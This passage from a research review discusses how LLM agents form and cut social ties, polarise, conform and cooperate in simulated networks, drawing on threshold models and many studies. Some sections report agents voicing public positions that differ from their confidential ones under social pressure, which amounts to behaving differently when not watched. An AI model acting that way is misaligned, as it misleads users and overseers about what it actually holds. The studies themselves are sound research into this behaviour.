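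Changing the network late had much less effect. After 35 rounds on partisan alignment, Piao and colleagues tried five interventions for another five rounds. Letting agents hear only from moderate opponents changed opinions by about 2%, and random contact affected only the right-leaning camp. Telling agents to be open to persuasion reduced polarisation, measured as the average distance from neutral, by 11.8%, and neutral messages from an influential agent reduced it by 8.8%. Telling agents to seek out diverse partners did little, because by then they had almost stopped changing contacts.

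This looks like hysteresis, but the division had 35 rounds to develop and the test lasted only five, so the network changes may have needed more time. In a related experiment on abortion, encouraging agents to be open-minded reduced polarisation by only about 1% when they kept their usual contacts, but it worked better when they heard only from the other side.

### Rewiring a real network

Piao and colleagues started with an artificial network and random opinions, whereas Gu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation*, started with real Twitter users discussing COVID-19 vaccines or the war in Ukraine. Each agent received one user's recent posts. It then read some of its contacts' posts, wrote a new post, and sometimes dropped a contact and followed someone else. Its position could also change, because each new post reflected what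 the agent had just read.

After 2,000 steps, the researchers compared the simulated networks with real data on measures including modularity, which is high when many more ties fall inside communities than chance would produce. The real vaccine network scored 0.713, while the simulated one scored 0.686 with ChatGPT and 0.730 with the open model Gemma. The real Ukraine network scored 0.371, while the simulated one scored 0.384 with Gemini and 0.414 with a rule-based model of unfollowing. But every simulation started with communities from a real network, so a close match is weaker evidence than if the agents had built the communities themselves.

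In 2026 the same group, Gu, Luo and colleagues, published a more controlled version, *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties*. A preset probability determines when an agent reconsiders its ties. The language model then chooses at most one contact to unfollow and one new user to follow, normally from five random candidates. This is rewiring in the strict sense, since the number of ties stays about constant.

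The five language models tested reproduced the real networks' modularity better than the rule-based model did. On the vaccine data, their average error was 0.026 to 0.029, compared with 0.064 for the rule-based model and 0.116 when ties and opinions changed at random. On data from the social network Bluesky, however, the rule-based model more accurately reproduced how often users with similar opinions were connected and the typical distance between users.

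The agents were much worse at reproducing changes of position. Among users whose stance changed, the language models predicted the new stance correctly 34% to 46% of the time, compared with 33% for random updates. Accuracy over all users was typically 80% to 90%, but only because most people never changed their stance. A simulation can therefore match the shape of a real network and still be a poor guide to who persuades whom.

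### When more rewiring means weaker communities

In the coevolving voter models, more rewiring splits a population sooner, but Gu and colleagues' 2026 paper found that more frequent rewiring made modularity fall faster. This is likely because the networks started with strong communities, so a stranger picked at random probably belongs to a different community from the agent's. Even if the agent chooses the most agreeable of five strangers, the new tie will often link two communities where the old tie was within one.

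The final modularity on the vaccine data depended on which candidates the platform offered:

| Candidates the agent can choose from | Final modularity |
|---|---|
| Users with the most similar posts | 0.745 |
| Contacts of contacts | 0.711 |
| Users with the least similar posts | 0.694 |
| Random users | 0.689 |
| Users farthest away in the network | 0.679 |

Modularity measures division into communities of any origin, including shared interests, so it can fall even while agents sort themselves by position. The paper's polarisation score is the difference between the share of posts in favour of vaccines and the share against, so a population split 50 to 50 scores zero and a unanimous one scores the maximum. Suggesting contacts of contacts raised this score the most, which means the population became more one-sided. That is almost the opposite of forming two camps.

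Disagreement may not have been the main reason for cutting ties. When the models explained why they had unfollowed someone, they often called the posts repetitive or uninformative. The researchers sorted the explanations into five groups: relationships, emotional tone, usefulness, moral values and information quality. None of these groups is for disagreement alone, so we can't tell from the results how many ties were cut over it. A model's explanation may also differ from what determined its choice.

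Different language models agreed more about whom to drop than about whom to add. Given identical situations, two models chose the same contact to unfollow 58% to 74% of the time, but the same new contact only about half the time. In a population running on several models, agents might therefore cut similar ties but form different new ones.

### Opposed opinions without separate networks

Both of these designs prompt agents to reconsider their ties, whereas in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), an active agent could post, reply, like, follow, unfollow or do nothing in each round. Agents didn't have to replace the ties they cut, and their positions could also change. The study ran 991 simulations, most with 100 agents over 30 rounds, and varied the mix of personalities by describing traits in each agent's prompt. Every five rounds, it asked the agents privately for their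 opinions.

With the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, opinions usually converged. In a typical run with very agreeable agents, 98 of 100 ended on the same side of the gun control debate. Only the population high in neuroticism, the tendency towards negative emotions, stayed almost evenly split until the end, at 51 to 49 in a typical run.

Agents on these opposing sides could cut ties, but they didn't form camps in the network. Bin Tareaf measured whether agents tended to be tied to others with similar opinions, on a scale where zero means no tendency. The average was −0.02, and no mix of personalities changed it by more than 0.024.

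The agents may have had too little time to form camps. Each acted about 12 times in a run, and every unfollow took the place of a post or reply. But agents did avoid opponents in conversation. In the agreeable population, 4% of replies (25 of 598) went to someone on the other side, compared with 17% (72 of 435) in the baseline population. The agreeable population had only about a sixth fewer opposing pairs, which is too small a difference to explain the drop. A tie can stop carrying influence long before anyone cuts it, and a record of follows and unfollows would not show this.

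The effect of neuroticism also depended on the model. It made opinions more varied with Llama, slightly more varied with Qwen2.5-14B, and much less varied with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The study therefore shows that a prompt can keep a population divided, but not that any particular personality will do so.

### A social network of AI agents

Chirper.ai is a social media platform where every account is an AI agent. A person creates the agent, usually with a short description called a backstory, and the agent decides what to post and whom to follow or unfollow. It remembers its past actions, and its opinions are not fixed.

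In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents over about a year. Posts by agents in the same community were 1.22 times as similar as posts by agents outside it. To see whether the similarity came before the tie, they looked at when one agent followed another, and found that agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow agents who were already similar to them.

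The similarity between connected agents also rose about sixfold over a year. This was true even of the 4,805 agents with no backstory, so matching backstories can't be the whole explanation. Agents that had a backstory drifted away from it in their posts. Hashemi and Macy regard this as evidence of social influence, but Dhayalkar's results suggest that agents running on similar models might also drift in the same direction without any contact. Comparing connected agents with unconnected ones over the same year would help separate the two explanations.

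Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, addressed this problem more directly, though they studied gendered language rather than opinions. They scored each agent on the platform weekly from 0 to 100 for how feminine or masculine its language was. They then estimated whether agents tended to follow others with similar scores, and whether an agent's score moved towards the average of those it followed. The second estimate controlled for changes common to all agents in a given week and for each agent's usual style. They found evidence of both selection and influence.

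Neither study shows camps of the kind that threshold models predict. Two agents can write similar posts about gun control and take opposite sides, and using gendered language doesn't put an agent on one side of a dispute. Some agents on the platform did take opposed positions, with some using the hashtag #KillAllHumans and others #SaveHumanity. On party politics, 7,185 agents leaned liberal and 943 conservative. Fadaei and colleagues' networks are cumulative, so a follow stays in the data even if the agent later unfollows. Their results are about how ties form and can't show whether disagreement ends them.

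### What prompts and platforms contribute

People design much of the situation in which these agents choose their ties. Piao and colleagues never told their simulated agents to prefer their own side, but they did tell each agent that it cares about the issue, and the only information they gave it about a contact was that contact's opinion and reasons. When an agent decided whether it would enjoy more conversation with a contact, it had no shared hobby or useful information to weigh against a disagreement.

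Giving agents more detailed profiles doesn't necessarily prevent division. When researchers gave agents ages, genders, religions and political orientations and let them form ties, religion and politics fragmented the networks most, while age and gender had more gradual effects. The researchers assigned these traits in advance, so the agents sorted themselves more by label than by positions they had reached themselves.

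The platform influences whether camps form mainly through the contacts it offers, as the results on rewiring real networks show. Ranking posts by agreement made less difference. Bin Tareaf's platform normally showed agents more posts from others with similar opinions. When he removed this ranking, 33 of 36 effects of personality on polarisation kept their direction.

Sometimes the choice of language model prevents a second camp from forming. In a feasibility test in Gu and colleagues' 2026 paper, which began with mostly neutral opinions on vaccines, ChatGPT agents split into opposing clusters while Gemini agents moved towards agreement. Gemini often produced neutral or supportive posts even when told to write strongly opposed ones, so there were fewer posts to draw other agents into an anti-vaccine camp.

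Agents also choose contacts for reasons unrelated to position. In a July 2026 study, language-model agents picked their own collaborators, and already prominent agents became increasingly likely to attract more. The most central agents sometimes ran on weaker models that were smaller or older. If an assistant keeps a popular partner despite a disagreement, that tie can carry influence between camps. But popularity can also favour one side. In Piao and colleagues' simulations, the 20 agents with the most incoming ties had 2.35 times the average number, and 87% of them were on the left.

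### Would sorting alone produce these results?

Much of the pattern in the ties can be explained without a threshold or social influence. Suppose agents belong to two equal camps, never change position, and replace each dropped contact with a random agent. Half of the new ties then lead to opponents, so the mix of ties settles when agents drop as many opponents as allies each round. In Piao and colleagues' simulations, 55% to 82% of interactions were within a camp and 7% to 10% were between camps. Sorting alone would produce these proportions if a tie to an opponent were roughly five to eleven times as likely to break as a tie to an ally. Henry and colleagues' model of segregation works the same way.

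Some agents must have changed their positions, because sorting can't explain why neutral agents took sides or why one side reached 75% when agents couldn't choose their contacts. But these changes could come from model bias, or from influence that grows in proportion to the number of opposing contacts, as in the coevolving voter models, which produce two camps without thresholds.

The field data can't answer this question. Fadaei and colleagues related changes in an agent's language to the average language of the agents it followed. Their equation assumes that equal changes in this average always have equal effects, so it can detect influence but not reinforcement.

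A test for reinforcement would count how many of an agent's contacts oppose it and measure how often it switches. For an agent with four contacts, the table compares proportional copying with a soft threshold, using El and colleagues' rule with a weight of 1 and no lean:

| Opposing contacts | Chance of switching, proportional | Chance of switching, soft threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 12% |
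| 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 88% |

This difference matters when agents can cut ties. If an agent with three opposing contacts replaces one of them with an ally, its chance of switching falls by 25 percentage points under proportional copying and by 38 under the soft threshold. As with the coupon results, losing a tie matters more when agents respond to reinforcement. The logs of a simulation like Piao and colleagues' should contain the data for this test, since the program tracks which messages each agent received before it updated its opinion.

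Even a clear threshold in those data would not show what severance does. That requires running the same agents, with the same prompts, starting positions and network, under different rules for ties:

- Ties never change.
- Agents can cut ties over disagreement, with no replacement.
- Agents can cut ties over disagreement and receive a random new contact for each.
- The program replaces the same number of ties at random, whatever the agents' positions.

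Comparing the first two would isolate the effect of severance. The third would add the effect of new contacts, and the fourth would show how much of the result comes from turnover alone. Nobody has published this comparison for AI agents. Piao and colleagues' fixed network comes closest, but fixing the ties removed both the cuts and the new contacts, so it can't separate their effects. The random baseline in Gu and colleagues' 2026 paper randomised opinions as well as ties. In Bin Tareaf's simulations, removing "unfollow" from the list of actions would be enough to turn severance off.

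## Does the prospect of losing partners change an agent's position?

In theory, the prospect of losing partners can change an agent's position, because it gives the agent a reason to conform. That reason is stronger when the partners are more valuable to the agent. The models discussed so far omit this incentive. Each agent's threshold is set in advance, and when ties break, agents respond only to their remaining contacts. It is much less clear whether AI agents anticipate such losses in practice. Some AI models conform more when a prompt describes a continuing relationship, but no published experiment shows an agent changing its position to stop a contact from leaving.

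### Thresholds from payoffs

Morris's model, which supplied the test for groups that block a cascade, derives thresholds from payoffs. Each agent plays a coordination game with all its contacts and must take the same position towards every one of them. In a simple version, two agents earn $a$ each if both hold A, $b$ each if both hold B, and nothing if they differ. If a share $x$ of an agent's contacts hold A, it earns $ax$ per contact by taking A and $b(1-x)$ by taking B. A is therefore the better choice when

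$$x>\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If agreeing on A has a payoff of 7 and agreeing on B has a payoff of 3, the threshold for A is 0.3. If the payoffs are equal, it is 0.5. So the better of two contract formats can spread from a smaller share of early adopters.

In this game, an agent that disagrees with a contact loses the gain from that meeting but can meet the contact again. If the tie is cut, the agent also loses every later meeting with that contact.

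### What a tie is worth

The following case is an illustration, not a published model. An agent has $k$ ties, each worth $v$ to it. It prefers B, and taking B is worth an extra $u$ whatever its contacts do. Every contact that disagrees with it will leave, and the agent knows this. If a share $x$ of its contacts hold A, taking A keeps ties worth $vxk$. Taking B keeps the other ties and adds $u$, for a total of $u+v(1-x)k$. The agent takes A only if

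$$x>\frac12+\frac{u}{2vk}.$$

Contacts that hold A must outnumber those that hold B by more than $u/v$, the number of ties that the agent's preference is worth.

| Value of the preference, in ties ($u/v$) | Number of ties ($k$) | Share of contacts that must hold A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | More than 70% |
| 4 | 100 | More than 52% |
| 12 | 10 | The agent never conforms |
| 12 | 100 | More than 56% |

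If an agent has ten ties and values holding B as much as four ties, it switches to A once eight of its contacts hold A. If it values B as much as 12 ties, it keeps B even if that means losing all ten contacts.

If disagreement never ended ties, this agent would always take B, because it would keep all its ties. It has a threshold only because it foresees losing some of them. An agent that faces the same loss but doesn't foresee it takes B and then loses the contacts that disagree.

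The harder a partner is to replace, the more reason an agent has to conform rather than leave for a partner that agrees with it. A purchasing assistant that can find an equivalent supplier in a second has little reason to accept a contract format it doesn't want. It has a good reason to accept the format if switching suppliers means months of testing.

The formula has the same shape as the rule that El and colleagues fitted to their agents, in which a bias raises the threshold by a fixed number of contacts. A curve of that shape therefore does not prove foresight, since an agent that follows the majority with a slight bias would produce it too. The threshold falls as degree rises, as Baumann and Starnini measured, but it never drops below one half for an agent that prefers B.

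### Replacements, the future and other agents

The case leaves out replacement partners. If the agent can replace each lost contact with one worth three-quarters as much, it loses only a quarter of $v$ per contact, so a preference worth four ties outweighs the loss of all ten. Uncertainty about whether contacts will leave has a similar effect. If each disagreeing contact has only a 50% chance of leaving, the threshold with ten ties rises from 70% to 90%.

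The length of the relationship matters if it affects the value of a tie differently from the value of acting on a preference. If a tie benefits the agent in every later round but taking B benefits it only once, a long relationship favours conforming. If both benefit it in every round, the length makes no difference.

The prospect of losing partners can keep a whole group in a position that every member likes less. Suppose 11 agents all have ties to one another and hold A, but each prefers B by as much as it values four ties. An agent that switches alone loses all ten of its ties because the others cut them, so nobody switches. If everyone switched together, they would all keep their ties and be better off.

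If four agents switched to B at once, the other seven would all follow. Each of the seven would then have six contacts on A and four on B, so keeping A would be worth six ties and taking B would be worth eight.

Cutting ties can prevent this. Suppose the four care more about B than the others do and switch one at a time, and the others cut each one off before the next switches. Four agents switch, as before, but the remaining seven never see all four holding B at once. After the last cut, the seven see only one another, and all of them hold A. Keeping A is worth six ties to each, while switching alone is worth four, so they keep A.

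### Agreeing in public and disagreeing in private

From outside, these agents look like a committed camp. The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people respond to social pressure by publicly expressing preferences they don't hold. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) summarises his argument that a regime can depend on people not knowing how many others oppose it, and can collapse suddenly once they find out.

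Even if all 11 agents knew that everyone prefers B, they could still be stuck, because whoever moves first loses every tie. Publishing the results of a private survey would help only if it also led several of them to expect the others to move.

A sudden collapse also requires that private preferences survive years of public conformity. *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice* (2026) describes the concealed voter model, in which an agent can copy a neighbour's public opinion, express its own private one, or privately adopt the opinion it expresses in public. If agents often adopt their public opinions privately, no hidden opposition remains. Language models may keep some trace of their earlier view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise.

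YS tested whether AI populations can get stuck in this way, using 100 scenarios and eight models. In each scenario, 16 of 20 agents privately opposed a norm, such as a return to the office five days a week, and four supported it. The prompt told the opponents that they seemed to be in the minority and that they wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of them conformed in public. When YS removed both details from the prompt, 52% to 92% still did. These figures count neutral statements as conforming, so they include some agents that avoided taking a side.

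Conformity was highest in scenarios about social relationships, at 96%, and lowest in those about politics, at 78%. YS suggests that agents respond to the risk of damaging personal bonds, which would fit the tie-value formula. But the scenarios differ in many other ways, and nobody varied the value of a relationship within the same scenario.

After two rounds of discussion, YS added a message expressing serious concerns about the norm and asking whether anyone else shared them. It counted a cascade if open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. Cascades occurred in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, 26% with Qwen3 and at most 15% with the other six models. YS concludes that simulated societies may be more stable than human ones.

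However, one dissenter may have been too few. In the example with 11 agents, the others all follow if four agents switch, but none follow if only one does. Unless researchers vary the number of dissenters, they can't tell whether a population has no tipping point or one above the number they tested.

### Cooperation when partners can leave

Experiments that let participants drop partners mostly use cooperation games instead of disputes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps their money or gives some up so that others gain a larger amount. Even players who give nothing want generous partners, so usually only one side wants to end the tie, whereas in a dispute both may want to. The games can still show whether the risk of losing partners changes behaviour.

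The prospect of losing partners seems to change people's positions. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans* that cooperation stayed high when players could change partners often, but declined when the network was fixed, reshuffled at random or rarely updated. Players tended to drop those who had not cooperated, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

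Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017) point out in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* that two explanations fit that result, so it doesn't show that players were thinking ahead. Selfish players may cooperate strategically to keep profitable partners, or generous players may cooperate anyway and find one another once they can choose. To test which explanation was right, they classified people as selfish or generous beforehand and placed them in networks of one type or both. Similarly, an AI agent that agrees with its remaining contacts may have conformed to keep them, or those contacts may be the ones that already agreed with it.

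The effect of letting people leave also depends on how they leave. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), players could move around a grid, but this had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Groups of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds. Moving changes a player's whole neighbourhood, so it is a clumsy way to punish one bad partner.

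Early language models did not respond to lasting relationships as people do. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, telling the models to act as human players. People had cooperated stably on a fixed ring when the benefit-to-cost ratio was higher than the number of neighbours. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in every condition. GPT-4 responded to the payoffs in sparse networks, but in a direct comparison it cooperated more with random strangers than with fixed neighbours. An agent that valued future dealings would cooperate more with the fixed neighbours. Both models are now old, and none of these agents could end a tie.

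In more recent studies, agents can drop partners. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) had eight agents play 16 rounds of a similar game. The agents ran on small versions of Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3. Cooperating cost an agent 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After each round, agents could keep or remove a randomly chosen neighbour, or add a new one.

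With neutral instructions, agents cooperated 65% of the time. Those told to maximise their own wealth cooperated 89% of the time, close to the 93% rate among those told to maximise society's wealth. In a single round, an agent always earns more by not cooperating, so the agents maximising their own wealth may have cooperated to keep their partners. They might also have hoped that neighbours would cooperate in return, which would make sense even if ties never broke. Fardnia and colleagues didn't run a version with a fixed network, so we can't use their results to distinguish these motives.

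In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that letting agents change partners was not enough to sustain cooperation. Their 20 GPT-4o mini agents formed opinions of one another, gossiped, and decided whom to stay connected to. In a prisoner's dilemma, they ended up cooperating 93% of the time. Without reputation or gossip, the network still changed, but cooperation fell to 9%. With gossip but no stored reputations, it was 46%. An agent has little reason to behave well to keep its partners if they don't track its behavior. But Ren and colleagues didn't test agents that had reputations but couldn't cut ties, so the effect of cutting ties remains unknown.

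*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) let players end a match and move on to a new opponent, but did not examine partner choice in depth.

### A game of opinions and ties

Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, brought payoffs, opinions and changing ties together in one game. Each of 50 agents has a fixed private opinion $s_i$ and an expressed opinion $z_i$, both between $-1$ and 1, and listens to a set $S_i$ of five others. Its cost in each round is

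$$\sum_{j\in S_i}(z_i-z_j)^2+5\rho_i(z_i-s_i)^2.$$

The first part of the cost measures disagreement with the five, and the second measures how far the agent's expressed opinion is from its private one. The number $\rho_i$ is the agent's stubbornness. Some agents choose the opinion that minimises this cost given what their contacts last expressed. Such an agent expresses 0.4 if its stubbornness is 0.5, its private opinion is 0.8 and its contacts average 0.2.

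The other agents run on the language model Phi-4. They read their contacts' arguments and write replies, which a separate model converts to numbers. After every round, a fixed rule connects each agent to the five others whose expressed opinions are closest to its private opinion. The starting opinions came from Reddit comments on gun control and abortion.

Jiang and colleagues measured the price of anarchy, which is the total cost divided by the lowest possible total cost on the same network. It was 1.14 when all agents minimised their costs and 5.56 when all ran on Phi-4. About half of the difference arose because Phi-4 agents moved further from their own starting views. Their expressed opinions were also less spread out and their communities were weaker, so a population may look less polarised partly because its members have stopped voicing their original views.

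The game penalises these agents for leaving their starting view, but their prompts never asked them to minimise that penalty, so the 5.56 doesn't show that they were worse off by their own standards. The language-model agents also all ran on the same small model.

The game also doesn't test whether agents conform for fear of losing partners. The rule selects an agent's contacts by comparing their expressed opinions with its private one, so the agent can't directly lose any of them through what it expresses. It may lose others who listen to it, but its cost doesn't include them. The cost-minimising agents also look only one round ahead. If Phi-4 agents conformed more than these agents did, the rules gave them no direct reason to conform in order to keep partners.

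To model foresight, this game would have to include the loss of listeners in each agent's cost. A cost-minimising agent could then express a more moderate view to keep its audience, even if its own contacts agreed with it completely.

### Do AI agents anticipate losing ties?

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They told each of six models that it privately preferred one of two fruits to display in a room, and that several colleagues preferred the other. The model then voted publicly. The choice had no correct answer, so the colleagues' opinions could not be evidence of one.

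Four models conformed more when the prompt described their colleagues as regular teammates they would keep working with than when it described them as temporary collaborators they would not meet again. One of the four, GPT-5.1, had barely responded to having its vote made public. Of the other two models, one always conformed and the other never did.

However, the teammates had also worked with the agent before, while the temporary collaborators were strangers. Agents may have conformed out of familiarity or loyalty, without considering how disagreement would affect them later. The agents were not told in the prompt that the teammates might leave.

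Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) separated past and future in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*. They gave ten models roles in a workplace, political or academic decision, and collected a public statement and a confidential one in every turn. When a model had something to lose by disagreeing, its two statements supported different sides about 40% of the time, compared with 3% otherwise.

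Their figures for individual models show that the past mattered at least as much as the future. Averaged over the ten models, public and confidential positions differed in 46% of turns when the prompt stressed a past relationship, such as a debt to a sponsor, and in 34% when it stressed future dependence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's positions differed about 90% of the time in both cases, and Claude Opus 4.6's differed 9% of the time. An agent concerned only with future losses would have little reason to respond to a past favour, so many models seem to respond to social obligations in general, which may include the prospect of losing a partner. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues caution that a confidential answer isn't necessarily what a model believes.

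Some evidence counts against the idea that agents plan ahead. *CoopEval* (2026) tested ways to sustain cooperation among language models. In its games with reputations, agents tended to cooperate more when further rounds were less likely. Agents that cooperated for the sake of future benefits would cooperate less in that case. The agents still often mentioned trust or strategic influence when they explained their decisions, so their explanations are weak evidence that they were planning ahead.

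Training may explain why agents conform when they face no real threat. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) points out that the "peers" in a typical conformity test are lines of text that can't respond to the agent. It suggests that models have learned from human writing to act as though agreement matters, even where nobody can reward or punish them. Such an agent might conform when its partners are worthless, or fail to conform when they are valuable, because its habit doesn't reliably depend on what it stands to lose.

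Anagnou and Salge propose placing models among agents that can reward or sanction disagreement, then removing that power to see whether the behaviour disappears. To study cutting ties, researchers could tell agents that contacts who disagree with them will leave, and vary how valuable a contact is and how easy it is to replace. Agents that weigh the loss should conform more as contacts become more valuable, but should lose this reason to conform when they can find an equally good replacement without effort. The test would need to record which position agents act on, because Anagnou and Salge warn that a model may apologise and promise to change without doing so.

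## Which assumptions fail for AI systems?

Most of the assumptions behind threshold models need adjusting before they fit AI agents, and two probably need replacing. One is that a contact influences an agent only through the position the contact holds. The other is that the same agents and ties last from one step to the next.

### A crowd of copies

Granovetter's riot spreads because its 100 members have 100 different thresholds. If all 100 instead had a threshold of 25, nobody would start. If 24 committed rioters then arrived from elsewhere, nobody would join them, but if 25 arrived, all 100 would join at once.

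Copies of one AI model are not quite this uniform, because chance makes their effective thresholds vary. But they share a response function, so the outcome depends on which model they run on. Suppose everyone sees everyone, 20 committed agents hold B, and 80 others hold A. Agents running on model X switch once 20 agents hold B, and agents running on model Y switch once 70 do. If the 80 are half X and half Y, the 40 X agents switch, which makes 60 B-holders, and the Y agents stay with A. If all 80 run on X, everyone ends up with B. If all 80 run on Y, nobody switches. If X and Y are equally likely, the expected number of B-holders in a single-model population is also 60, but the actual number will be either 100 or 20.

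Adding agents doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) studies how improbable it becomes, as a population grows, that a single individual sets off a large cascade. An unusual mix of thresholds becomes less likely as a crowd of strangers grows, but if an AI model has an unusually low threshold, all its copies do too, however many are added.

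Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how alike copies are in their mistakes. Ten agents running Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation $\rho$ between two agents' errors was about 0.70. The number of independent forecasters that would carry as much information as $N$ such agents is

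$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

which is about 1.4 for ten agents and can never exceed $1/\rho$, or 1.43, however many copies join. Training on human preferences seems to be a large part of the cause. In one model with 70 billion parameters, that step raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75.

Even unrelated agents would show some of this correlation, because they would all tend to get hard questions wrong. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any such measurement depends on the chosen baseline for independence and on which models and questions it covers. Begin and colleagues' comparison on the same questions is therefore more informative than the 1.4. They found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models.

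In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) studied what copies of a model do once they talk to each other. They gave 25 agents, all running on the same small model, views on a contested question such as abortion, with 12 on each side and one neutral. The agents exchanged arguments for ten rounds on a fixed network. In matching solo runs, the same agents reread only their own earlier reasoning. The variance of opinions fell by 44% on average in the solo runs and by 70% to 86% in the groups, depending on the network.

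In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side. In 21 of these, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. Agents that simply averaged their neighbours' views would have met near the middle, so this looks more like collective tipping. Two firm camps of at least seven agents each survived in only two runs. However, the communities in these networks were unrelated to the agents' opinions, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if agents had already sorted themselves into communities by opinion.

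Copies of the same model can also fail to choose differently when doing so would benefit them. In the minority game, each player picks one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 agents play it, some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on a weaker model. A single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent did slightly better than the others, but six did worse because they tended to choose the same side. Each agent could have used a private random number to break this pattern, but few choices followed the number. This was a small pilot with one pair of models.

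To apply to AI systems, a threshold model needs a measured response function for each AI model and must include the mix of AI models in its starting conditions. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) ran 1,280 simulations for *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*. When every agent ran on a general-purpose model, simple rules in which agents mostly keep their beliefs reproduced the collective outcome. When specialist models were added, predicting that outcome also required knowing the mix of beliefs in the population, and predicting individual changes required knowing each agent's identity. Giving agents different personas had little effect on the consensus.

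### Positions that spread without neighbours

Cutting every tie between two camps freezes a disagreement only if agents whose contacts all agree with them never switch.

In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) had pairs of agents with the same strong political view talk to each other. They tested nine models, most of them from 2024 or earlier, on eight topics. Agents often abandoned the view they had both started with, usually moving from a conservative position to a liberal one. When Mixtral agents discussed climate change, this happened in 92% of conversations between two conservative agents, and in 96% and 86% of conversations in groups of five and ten. When the researchers directly asked agents with the same instructions for their opinions, most models stayed in character.

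The design probably exaggerates the drift. A separate model rated each message, and the program rewrote the agent's instructions to match the rating, so one slip could become permanent. The conversation score also counts the largest deviation in each conversation, while the questionnaire score is an average. But these design choices don't explain the first slip, which happened without an opposing neighbour to cause it.

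El and colleagues' rule can represent such a lean. Suppose an agent has four friendly contacts, each with a weight of 1, and a lean of $g=-2$ against position 1. If all four contacts hold position 1, the agent still takes position 0 in 12% of rounds. This rises to 50% once one contact has switched to position 0, and to 88% once two have. In a camp where everyone holds position 0, an agent takes position 1 in only about 0.25% of rounds. A camp that holds position 1 therefore breaks up even if its members cut all ties to the other camp, because their own lean drives them to switch. The two camps could end up agreeing with no tie between them.

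Asking agents one at a time can fail to show which option a group of them will settle on. Flint and colleagues found that four models had almost no individual preference between "her" and "his", yet groups running on two of the models settled on "her" and groups running on the other two settled on "his". Also, not every model drifts towards a single position. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, repeatedly surveyed ten agents that had moderately firm views on subsidies for electric cars and did not communicate with anyone. The standard deviation of their opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, started at 0.47. It fell to 0.14 with Claude Opus 5 and rose to 0.60 with GPT-4.1.

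### Which way do political opinions drift?

Several studies report a drift to the left, but others report moderation or a move to the extremes. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Republican and Democratic agents both moved towards the view that the model expressed without a persona, even when they debated only agents of their own party. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), Republican agents also moved towards Democrats, while Democrats stayed roughly where they were. On some topics, though, like-minded groups became more extreme. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) reports that agents converged towards neutral under every model, network and recommender tested, whereas most of Fadel and colleagues' groups became more extreme.

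Newer models give conflicting results. When Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues let agents discuss car subsidies, the average opinion of supporters running on GPT-4.1 rose from 0.67 to 0.91. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best-fitting description was a drift towards −0.29, where negative values mean considering subsidies wasteful.

Some of these results could come from one process, in which every agent drifts towards the model's default view. Suppose opinions run from −2 on the left to 2 on the right, and the default is −0.5. A Republican agent that starts at 2 could move 2.5 points left, and a Democratic agent that starts at −2 could move 1.5 points right. One researcher could report this as a leftward drift and another as a loss of polarisation. Fine-tuning provides the best evidence for such a pull. In the 2024 study, retraining the model towards a Republican viewpoint changed how the agents drifted.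 In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, but different political training material could substantially change that ordering.

A pull towards the default view can't by itself explain why some like-minded groups become more extreme. The explanation also needs reinforcement, or a default that is more extreme than where the group started.

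Measurement also explains some of the conflict. Bandaru and colleagues found that Republican agents moved much further from their opening view when the prompt announced a closing statement than when it didn't. In a check by Coppolillo and colleagues, the model that normally rated messages found no rightward drift in liberal conversations, while a second model found it in 30% of the same conversations.

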